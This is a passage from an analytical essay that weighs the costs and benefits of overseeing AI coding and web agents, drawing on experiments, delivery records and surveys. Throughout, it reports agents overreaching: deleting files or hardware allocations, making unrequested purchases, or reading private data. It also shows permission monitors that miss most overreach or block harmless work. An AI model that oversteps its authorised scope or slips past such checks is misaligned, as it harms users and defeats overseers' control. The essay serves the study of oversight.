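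The product blocked 19% of the overreaching actions and 20% of the harmless ones, so it was no more likely to block an overreaching action than a harmless one. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with the check on and 29.7% with it off, a difference of four tasks.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from China, blocked harmless actions slightly more often than overreaching ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Using a stronger model for the check didn't reliably help.

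This was because 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request naming the environment, owner and software component the agent was allowed to act on, and reran the checks on the same actions.

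| Test | Harmless actions blocked, per 1,000 | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff use, first pass only | 85 | 6.6% |
| Anthropic, staff use, both passes | 4 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, Claude Code | 198 | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests, three products | 103 to 365 | 54% to 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated, three products | about 20 to 30 | 8% to 26% |

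The statement had an even larger effect on the agents themselves. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statement, none of the 384 runs produced an overreaching action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

This is some of the best experimental evidence for the savings argument, because a control that makes nobody wait improved both safety and the amount of work completed. But the statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how long people would take to write such statements, or what happens when the statements are wrong.

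### What the approver can see

People face a similar problem when a prompt leaves out what they need to know. A request to send a file to an approved recipient looks harmless unless the approver knows the file contains data the user wanted kept private. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

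| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further gain from rearranging it is uncertain, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

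People using the last display took 17 seconds longer per request than those using the short description, and stopped 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests. If each approved unsafe request loses 600 minutes, as in the running example, the fuller display saves time overall when more than about one request in 650 is unsafe. But people using it also refused about six more of every 100 legitimate requests. If each wrongful refusal loses five minutes, the threshold rises to about one in 320. A company whose agents rarely make unsafe requests could therefore lose time by giving approvers more to read, even though they would make better decisions.

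Poor prompts also seem to matter outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

One remedy is to ask people less often, so that they have more attention for the prompts that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group was asked to approve or reject every action.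 A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had forwarded to them, including all seven overreaching ones. A third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The group that had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreach in an average of 142 seconds, while the group with the AI reviewer blocked 54% in 120 seconds. The reviewer flagged every action that deserved attention, but people approved 46% of those actions. Having fewer prompts didn't make them stricter, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

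The rule-writers did worst, blocking 40% of overreaching actions and taking 129 seconds, including the time to write the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Comparisons with this group are less reliable than the others because Yan recruited extra people for it after the initial random assignment. The definition of overreach is also strict. It includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants approved and some presumably wanted.

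In these experiments, people caught 14% of planted commands, 45% of unsafe requests that came with only a short description, and 60% of an assistant's overreach. The experiments differed both in their tasks and in how often problems appeared. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session, while half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, and people who keep finding problems probably look harder for the next one. Real agents rarely overreach, so 14% is likely to be closer to the share a company would catch by approving individual commands.

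### Checking finished work

A reviewer can also read the record of what the agent did after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach using Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first experiment, participants supervised three tasks at once using the standard record, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

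The second study replaced the list with shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longer with the checklist, about 525 seconds per task instead of 390. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

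In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the checklist plus the full record with the record alone. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

| | Record alone | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s |
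| Confidence after finding an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, and with only twelve people, both it and the time savings could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying because, with the checklist, people were on average more confident after missing an error than after finding one. A company that asked its reviewers about the new display would probably get favourable answers.

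Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the same overconfidence in programming. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the supplied automated tests. Participants knew those tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. After 79% of their misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. When a failed test exposed the defect, they readily identified it.

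Tasks in which people fixed the hidden defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for other tasks. Some of that difference was time spent on the repair, so checking alone added less than five minutes. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that long use of AI erodes the skills needed for oversight, companies' reviewers may get worse as they gain experience with agents.

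Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with people looking harder just after seeing a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that seeing the results of the first three tasks didn't make people's confidence more accurate.

### Agents with and without human help

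Few experiments measure both whether a task gets done and how much human time it takes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Many agents let the user check only the final result. If it is wrong, the user has to find the first error and explain the correction, and then the agent redoes everything from that point. This happens often, because an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without error only about 60% of the time.

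More frequent checks make an error quicker to find and leave fewer steps to redo, but every check takes time. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time, given the chance of an error at each step and the time needed to confirm, diagnose and redo the step. They tested its schedule with 48 people, who each supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the extra checks.

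This is a direct case of checkpoints making work faster. The gain depends on errors that spread to later steps and that a user can recognise on sight. The agent's mistakes were also built into the simulation. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% for the agents of the time. Agents have become much more reliable since, so the program would schedule fewer checks for them.

Another approach is to let the agent work until it gets stuck. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent playing a crafting game asks a person for help after a set number of failures. Raising that number from one to three cut the person's share of the work on a hard task from nearly 30% to 10%. Beyond three, the success rate dropped sharply. On an easier task, the agent succeeded every time with limits up to five. Because the right limit depends on the difficulty of the task, a single company-wide rule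 would be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. The method also works only for failures the agent can detect, which excludes most of the errors that people missed in the studies of finished work.

Two papers compare web-browsing systems with and without human help, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the results as favouring human involvement. Both are weak evidence about oversight in an ordinary company. *Magentic-UI* (2025) used 162 tasks from a standard benchmark, but the "user" was another AI model, either more capable than the agent or supplied with extra information about the task. Any gain could come from that extra capability or information, and the test couldn't measure how much time a real user would spend. The humans in *CowPilot* (2025) were three of the system's own authors, who worked through 27 tasks.

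People differ in how much autonomy they want an agent to have. In *HiLSVA* (2026), twelve people tried a data-visualisation agent at three levels of autonomy and then chose one for the final task. Seven chose full autonomy and five kept more control.

### Checks that take time and catch little

Asking a person to approve a long series of individual commands is the clearest waste of time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and at that speed reading 1,000 prompts takes 2.2 hours. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous ones spends about 13 hours for each catch. At 5%, the rate Anthropic found late in a session, each catch takes about 44 hours. A failure in the running example takes 10 hours to repair, so even a fresh reviewer would lose more time than they saved. If a failure couldn't be undone and set the work back 100 hours,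 either reviewer would save time, but an automated check would catch far more while taking almost none of the reviewer's time.

It is less clear whether reviewing finished work saves time when the work has already passed its tests. The 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught is just below the 42% at which the five-minute review in the running example breaks even, while the advanced programmers' 57% is well above it. Such a review may therefore save time if skilled people do it but lose time if it is given to whoever is available. Automated checks also waste time when nobody has stated the limits of the task, because they then block harmless work about as often as they block overreach.

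Reviewing an agent's plan before it starts might be a better use of attention than approving each action. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read the plans, but they may be rejecting them because of taste or a change of mind. None of these experiments planted a dangerous step in a plan to see whether anyone would notice.

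## Usage and delivery records from AI agents at work

Experiments can measure how many bad actions a reviewer catches, but few run long enough to show whether a company delivers more. Delivery records can show this, because software teams' tools log the time of every proposal, review, merge and repair. However, the teams were not randomly assigned their level of oversight, so other differences between them could explain the results. The companies that publish the largest collections of records also sell products that the results help to promote.

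### More work, slower review, more incidents

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It comes from Faros, which sells software for tracking and controlling engineering work. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest use of AI tools to the two with the highest.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
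|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Median time in review | +441% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |

Faros reports a 31% increase in pull requests merged without review, but it doesn't publish the share that go unreviewed. If that share was 10% before, it would now be about 13% if Faros means that the proportion rose by 31%. If Faros means the number of unreviewed pull requests, the share would be only about 11%, because total merges also rose.

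Comparing each team with itself removes fixed differences between companies. But most teams probably used AI most in the final quarters, so the comparison also reflects everything else that changed over two years, such as staff cuts or better recording of incidents. Faros advertises its findings as "Correlation, not coincidence". Its significance tests do make coincidence unlikely, but they can't rule out a third factor behind the correlation.

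The 243% rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If monthly incidents rose 58% and merges rose 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen about 36%, unless the teams shrank a lot. The same calculation roughly works for bugs. Faros reports 54% more bugs per developer, which implies 33% more per pull request, close to the 29% in the table. Perhaps the incident figures come from different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents pull the average up. I trust the direction of the change more than its reported size.

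Pull requests also got 51% larger, so with 29% more bugs in them, the number of bugs per line changed may have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it plans to check whether the deterioration remains after adjusting for size.

Agents that started work on their own opened fewer than 1% of these pull requests. The figures therefore mostly describe developers who write code with AI, including agents they direct, and are only indirect evidence about autonomous agents.

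### Too much review or too little?

One reading is that review has become the bottleneck, with more and larger changes queuing for the same reviewers. In the earlier queue example, where a reviewer can clear 10 changes an hour and receives 8, a 20% increase in arrivals would be enough to multiply the delay by 5.4, equivalent to a 441% rise. The median wait for a review to start rose 157%. In the tenth of the dataset that tracks deployments, teams deployed 11% less often even though they wrote more code. If this reading is right, lighter or faster review would release work that is already finished.

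The other reading is that skipped review causes the incidents. Overloaded reviewers let changes through unread, some of those changes fail, and the repairs use up the time the team saved.

Skipped reviews can explain only part of the rise in incidents. Unreviewed changes rose 31%, so even if they caused every incident, incidents would have risen only 31%, provided each change was no riskier than before. Monthly incidents rose 58%. Either the changes became riskier or the reviews that did take place became worse. Faros' records don't show which, because they count both a glance and a careful reading as a review.

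Faros favours the explanation that the code is already worse before anyone reviews it, which it calls "an authoring problem, not a review problem". It recommends giving AI tools better context and tests at the start, and sells a product for doing so. But it also recommends that every pull request be required to pass a check, by a person or an agent, before merging.

Both readings could be true, since a long review queue gives people a reason to skip review. To separate them, somebody would have to trace each incident to the change that caused it and record whether anyone had reviewed that change. If skipped review is causing the incidents, unreviewed changes should cause more of them than reviewed changes of the same size and type. The record should also split time in review into waiting and reading. If review is a bottleneck, most of the increase in review time should be waiting.

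Random assignment would give even better evidence. If a company randomly exempted some of its low-risk changes from review, and these went live sooner and failed no more often than the reviewed ones, the friction argument would be right about changes of that kind.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) measures how often merged pull requests from agents in public code need a follow-up fix, compared with human pull requests under the same conditions. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed agent changes in the same way would be directly relevant to whether oversight speeds up or slows down deployment.

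### What public code adds

Public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub record far more work by agents than Faros' customers do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and a person took part in the remaining 16%. Actual human oversight is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

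Projects seem to choose which agent changes to review by judging their risk, much in line with the arithmetic of review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human pull requests, the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Because the riskier agent changes are more likely to be reviewed, a plain comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes would make review look harmful.

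The share of agents' pull requests merged without review also fell steadily over the period studied, so at least in these projects, more agent work did not lead to less checking.

Agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones in every month of that study. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the same for all the agents it examined, and suggests that agents may get smaller, better-defined tasks, which would be a selection effect. Pull requests from OpenAI's Codex merged fastest, possibly because people give it the simplest work.

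When people do review agents' code, they seem to work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Agents' code can still merge quickly on average if many changes get no review, because the average combines those changes with the ones that get a long review.

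### Who gained from the extra code

CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. Each run is called a workflow. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows from 28 days in September 2025 and compares them with the year before. It measures throughput as the number of workflows run per day.

| Position among teams | Change in all workflows per day | Change on the main branch |
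|---|---|---|
| Median | +4% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +47% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +97% | +26% |

Outside the top group, developers tried out more changes on side branches but did not add more of them to the main branch, the shared version of the code from which teams usually release. CircleCI concludes that fewer than one team in twenty can turn faster coding into faster delivery.

Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, doubts that conclusion. A workflow run is neither a release nor a finished feature. The average workflow in the top group also lasts six seconds, which is hardly long enough to test anything. If that figure is correct, the teams with the largest gains may be testing the least per run. Bowley adds that one team ran more than 130,000 workflows a day, which would distort any average. That weakens CircleCI's headline figure of a 59% average increase but not the percentiles in the table.

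Another limitation is that the table compares the teams at a given rank in 2025 with the teams at that rank in 2024, which may not be the same teams. It therefore can't show whether any particular team sped up, or whether it did so after improving its checks.

CircleCI attributes the gap to testing, though nothing in the September data measures how well a team tests its code or whether it monitors live systems. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, credit the leading teams with investing in faster feedback and better test selection. They work on CircleCI's content and marketing, and they recommend its "autonomous validation" product. The consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored the study.

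The only real link comes from CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), which uses more than 20 million workflows from March 2026. At the median team, developers trigger nearly all automated runs by submitting code. That share falls to 83% in the top 5% of teams and 68% among the 20 busiest organisations. The remaining runs include scheduled tests, updates to outside software and checks on a version that has just gone live. Busier teams therefore do more checking that makes no developer wait, as we would expect from the savings argument.

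Throughput also counts these extra checks, so a team that schedules a test every hour moves up the ranking without delivering anything more. On the main branch, the top 5% ran 15.6 workflows a day and the median team ran 1.7, a ninefold gap. If 17% of the top group's main-branch runs were extra checks, the gap in submitted code would be nearer eightfold. If all the extra checks ran on the main branch, it could be as low as fourfold. The gap is large in either case, but it is linked to monitoring partly because throughput includes the checks themselves.

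The same problem affects CircleCI's new efficiency measure, the number of side-branch runs per main-branch run. The median is 3.9, while the 20 busiest organisations have a ratio of 1.3, which CircleCI takes as a sign that they catch faults early. But scheduled checks on the main branch also lower this ratio. If all the extra runs at those 20 organisations were scheduled checks, their ratio for submitted code would be nearly five, worse than the median.

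At every team size for which CircleCI gives the comparison, from 2–5 people upwards, the top teams ran roughly four times as many workflows as the median team of the same size. Team size alone therefore can't explain the gap, though skill, simpler software or better tests still could.

The records are more informative about the time lost to failed checks. In September 2025, 70.8% of main-branch workflows succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. By March 2026 the rate had recovered to 76.7%. CircleCI calculates that a team making five changes a day loses about 250 hours a year if its success rate drops from 90% to 70% and each failure takes an hour to fix. But many of these failures are faults that the checks stopped before release. If a test fails because of a real fault, the hour spent fixing it is much less than the ten hours that an escaped failure takes in the running example.

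### How supervision changes with experience

Agent logs give a closer view of oversight than merge records do. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users switched to full automatic approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits when people let the agent run longer.

The approval figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025. The highest figure, over 40%, is for people with 750 sessions, who must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach that number before publication. These users were unusually committed, and people who had a bad experience with the agent had probably left long before, so some of the apparent growth in trust may come from dissatisfied users leaving. The product also started everyone on manual approval, so some people may have just taken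 a while to change a setting they never wanted.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring but acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more input. People also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, they stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In 7%, they already had enough help to carry on alone.

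Agents also stop on their own to ask for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. These stops delay work only where the agent has detected a difficulty, so they should waste less time than requiring approval at every step.

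Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Step-by-step approval gets less practical as the number of steps grows. If complex tasks are also riskier, people are less involved in the tasks that most need their attention.

Data from Anthropic's own staff come closest to measuring outcomes. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models are the obvious explanation for both changes. The figures support reducing supervision as agents improve, but they don't show that reducing supervision made the agents more successful.

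Based on the study, Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, which it expects to add friction without necessarily improving safety. Such laws would also make its product slower to use. The study offers little support for the safety claim because it didn't compare harm under different approval rules. The experiment with 1,053 testers, in which people missed most dangerous commands, supports that claim better.

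### Automated approval in production

In August 2026, Anthropic published two comparisons from real use of its automated check. The first, mentioned earlier, found a 25% lead in pull requests among business customers who use the check. The second covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Of these, 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and 6.3% of those with manual approval did.

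A selection effect could produce the whole 25% difference. Suppose 30 out of 100 developers are heavy users who each ship 20 pull requests a month, and the other 70 are light users who each ship 10. Half of the heavy users and a fifth of the light users switch the check on. The adopters average 15.2 pull requests a month and the others 12.1, a difference of 25%, even though the check in this example has no effect on anyone's output.

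The check was optional for these customers, so differences of this kind are likely. On the plans where the check became the default in August, Anthropic could estimate the effect much more accurately by comparing each developer's output before and after the change, using developers who kept their old setting as the comparison group.

Even a real increase in pull requests might not speed up delivery, because the extra changes may have to wait for review. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests waiting for review in the morning. In the queue example, 25% more changes would use up all the reviewer's spare capacity, and the queue would grow without limit.

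The harm figures come from May and June 2026 and cover only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each flagged session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious at a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap between the two groups appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

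Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each type its system flagged. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions, and the system flagged 100 of the manual ones, about six of which contained serious harm. If it flagged 263 of the sessions with the automated check, about six of those would also contain serious harm, and the two groups would be equally safe. If it flagged fewer than 100 of the sessions with the check, the check would be even better than the published figures suggest.

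People also choose when to use each mode. A developer might keep manual approval for work on live systems, where serious harm is more likely, and use the automated check for everything else. Comparing only sessions in which the agent could reach the same system would remove much of this problem.

Manual approval is also often weak in practice. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run code in general-purpose programming languages without asking, which in effect lets it run almost anything. The automated check ignores these rules. In some "manual" sessions, probably nobody read the important commands, so the comparison may accurately reflect manual approval as people use it but underrate careful manual approval.

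Anthropic also reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, the check has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. It presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work. The number alone supports neither point, because at the 0.4% false positive rate Anthropic measured among its own staff, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

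Individual cases show more clearly what a block can save. Inside Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes and delete hardware allocations during training jobs on hundreds of chips. Repairing the damage would have taken far longer than any review. But Anthropic chose the three cases it describes, and it does not report how many harmful actions got through.

### Controls for twice the volume

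Spotify adapted its oversight when the number of code changes outgrew its reviewers. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the rise in merged changes led the company to revise its controls across engineering. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* gives an earlier figure of 76% more pull requests to review. The company responded by merging safe changes automatically and concentrating human review where it matters most.

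Spotify had a head start because it had been automating routine maintenance for years. It has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority with no person involved. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken about 208,000 hours. Its coding agent, Honk, now handles more complicated maintenance and runs builds to verify its work. A recent migration of Spotify's backend services to a new version of Java took three days. When an agent uses a pattern that Spotify discourages, an automated check flags it immediately, so the agent can correct the code before anyone reviews it.

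This year an automated upgrade at Spotify passed all the checks but still failed in production, affecting users. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* says that in response the company is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the software.

The scheduling rule delays automated changes by design. If a team works eight hours a day, five days a week, and changes become ready at random times, the changes will wait about 15 hours on average. This hardly matters for a routine upgrade. The rule takes none of a reviewer's time, and it means people who know the software are at work if it fails. An urgent security fix would need an exception.

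Another failure, on June 24, came from missing monitoring. Video episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours, because a batch job was competing with new uploads, a quality improvement had increased the computing needed for each episode, and a scheduling fault had cut capacity by about 10%. Valid episodes could wait in a queue without Spotify's systems alerting anyone. Singer, who runs technology and platforms at the company, calls the causes ordinary and does not blame AI-written code. An approver reviewing any one of these changes might well have passed it, since the delay came from their combination. Spotify has since started monitoring the whole process, added capacity, and lowered the priority of batch jobs.

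Singer also describes how small regressions can accumulate in Spotify's mobile app even when each release looks healthy. Faster development exposes them sooner. A checkpoint that judges one release at a time is poorly suited to catching these regressions, so Spotify also needs to measure across releases.

Spotify has a commercial reason to tell this story, since it sells Honk and its maintenance system to other companies. There is also no comparable company that doubled its changes without changing its controls. At least one customer has judged the results harshly. Gergely explains in *The Pulse* a decision to stop publishing video podcasts on Spotify after concluding that reliability "takes a back seat" there. Winning back such a publisher could take much longer than any of the repairs.

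## What companies report in surveys

Delivery records cover software teams, whose tools log their work. For other uses of AI agents, such as processing invoices or answering customers, much of the evidence comes from surveys of managers. In 2026, sponsors of such surveys used them to argue that governance slows AI down, that weak oversight leads to rework, and that companies with better controls get better results. In these surveys, "governance" usually means all the policies, reviews and approvals a company applies to AI, not only oversight of agents.

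### Reports of delay

OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior business decision-makers in eight markets in June and July 2026. All worked at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year.

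That threshold is easy to meet, because an extra form that complicated one project counts as much as a three-month wait. If governance affected one project in ten at random, a company with 30 projects would have a 96% chance of at least one affected project, even though 90% of all projects would have no trouble. The figure also doesn't separate reviews that stopped a bad project from reviews that held up a good one.

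IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI, across 33 geographies and 20 industries, from April to June 2026. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed "AI-driven action", which could mean launching an AI system or acting on what a system recommends. Some of the delay probably has other causes. 40% of the executives said that when performance measures pointed to a chance to improve results, their organisations discussed the decision but acted late.

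Unclear authority may be one of those causes. In the same survey, 73% said their organisations had identified which decisions need human oversight, but only 61% said their organisations had clearly defined who may decide what and applied this consistently. At least 12% therefore reported the first without the second. Naming an approver would speed up a project that is waiting because nobody knows who can approve it, so some of what executives call governance delay may come from having too few oversight arrangements in place.

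People's answers also seem to depend on their jobs. IBM's other large survey of the year, of 2,000 senior technology executives from January to April, produced nearly the opposite complaint. In that survey, 77% said AI adoption was outpacing governance, and 70% said business teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Both complaints could be true of the same company, since a review board can delay the projects it knows about while others go ahead without its review.

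OneTrust also tried to measure the labour involved in *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025), which compares one year with the year before. But if the number of AI projects grew by more than 40% over the same period, the time spent per project fell.

### Trouble after moving fast

The research firm Vanson Bourne, working with the consultancy Avanade, surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Among those that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Pogorelec gives no figures for companies that deployed slowly, so it is unclear whether fast deployers had these problems more often. Fast deployers probably have more AI in use, so they would report more problems even if each of their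 systems were as safe as those of slower companies.

Most of these managers wanted more speed and more control. Of all respondents, 87% said AI initiatives need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both. They evidently don't see the two as opposites, although it is easy to agree in a survey that a process should be both quicker and better.

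Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI agents, asked more directly about rework. Its 2026 survey covered 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Some were "builders", meaning engineers and architects, and the others were managers and executives. Sekuj (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them*, reports that 64% said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support. Among builders who said this:

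- 70% expected to significantly rebuild systems they had already shipped.
- 63% had discovered an agent using data or systems they weren't aware of.
- 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

The first figure would be good evidence for the savings argument if builders who had felt ready expected much less rebuilding, but Sekuj gives no figure for them. A team may also plan to rebuild a system that works well because a better model has since come out. And we can't tell from a team's plan to rebuild how many hours the work will take.

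Monte Carlo compares builders by who is accountable for an agent's failures. Where the engineering team alone was accountable, 70% of builders expected to rebuild and 63% had discovered unauthorised access. Where engineering and leadership explicitly shared accountability, the figures were 22% and 39%. The differences are large and concern an actual oversight measure. However, Monte Carlo reports the same 70% and 63% for a different group, builders who deployed too early. The two groups may overlap enough to match by chance, but a match on both questions raises the possibility that Monte Carlo mislabelled one of them. Each group is also only part of a sample of 260.

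Sekuj adds that shared accountability was associated with slower, more deliberate deployment. If so, those companies may have accepted a later first release in exchange for less rework, a trade the savings argument supports. The survey can't show whether they benefited overall.

In March 2026, *AI's Trust Crisis* (Thompson, 2026) reported that 53% of enterprises expect to rebuild their AI agent systems because they lack visibility into them. The article is about Monte Carlo's new agent-monitoring features and attributes the figure to the company. The figure may come from the same survey, since Thompson also reports that nearly a third of organisations couldn't disable or roll back a harmful agent within minutes, close to the 36% above. But Sekuj reports only that builders expected to rebuild, and gives poor visibility as the company's explanation. Because Thompson gives no sample size, dates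 or question wording, the 53% is not evidence of how much rebuilding poor monitoring causes.

### Going round the checkpoint

Surveys provide better evidence on whether people avoid slow approvals. In September, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies. Of the companies, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, and 47% had bypassed it at least once.

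Accounts of the bypass question differ slightly on the purpose of the bypass: an urgent deployment (EconoTimes), deploying AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*), or meeting a deadline (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). The difference matters because an exception for an urgent security fix may be good policy, while skipping review to meet a marketing date probably isn't. The figure also counts a company that did this once the same as one that does it every week. With 202 respondents, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way.

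In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents had seen staff turn to unapproved AI because the official tools or procedures came too slowly. The question asks both what employees did and why, and a senior manager may not know why. Slow purchasing or a busy IT department could also have delayed the tools without any approval step. Still, the respondents' explanation is plausible. A middle manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne that "blocking access doesn't work", and admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications.

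People who bypass a checkpoint usually bypass the log and the monitor too. Neely reports that 26% of the companies in EY's survey couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. A slow checkpoint can therefore leave a company knowing less about its agents than a quick one would, if more people bypass it.

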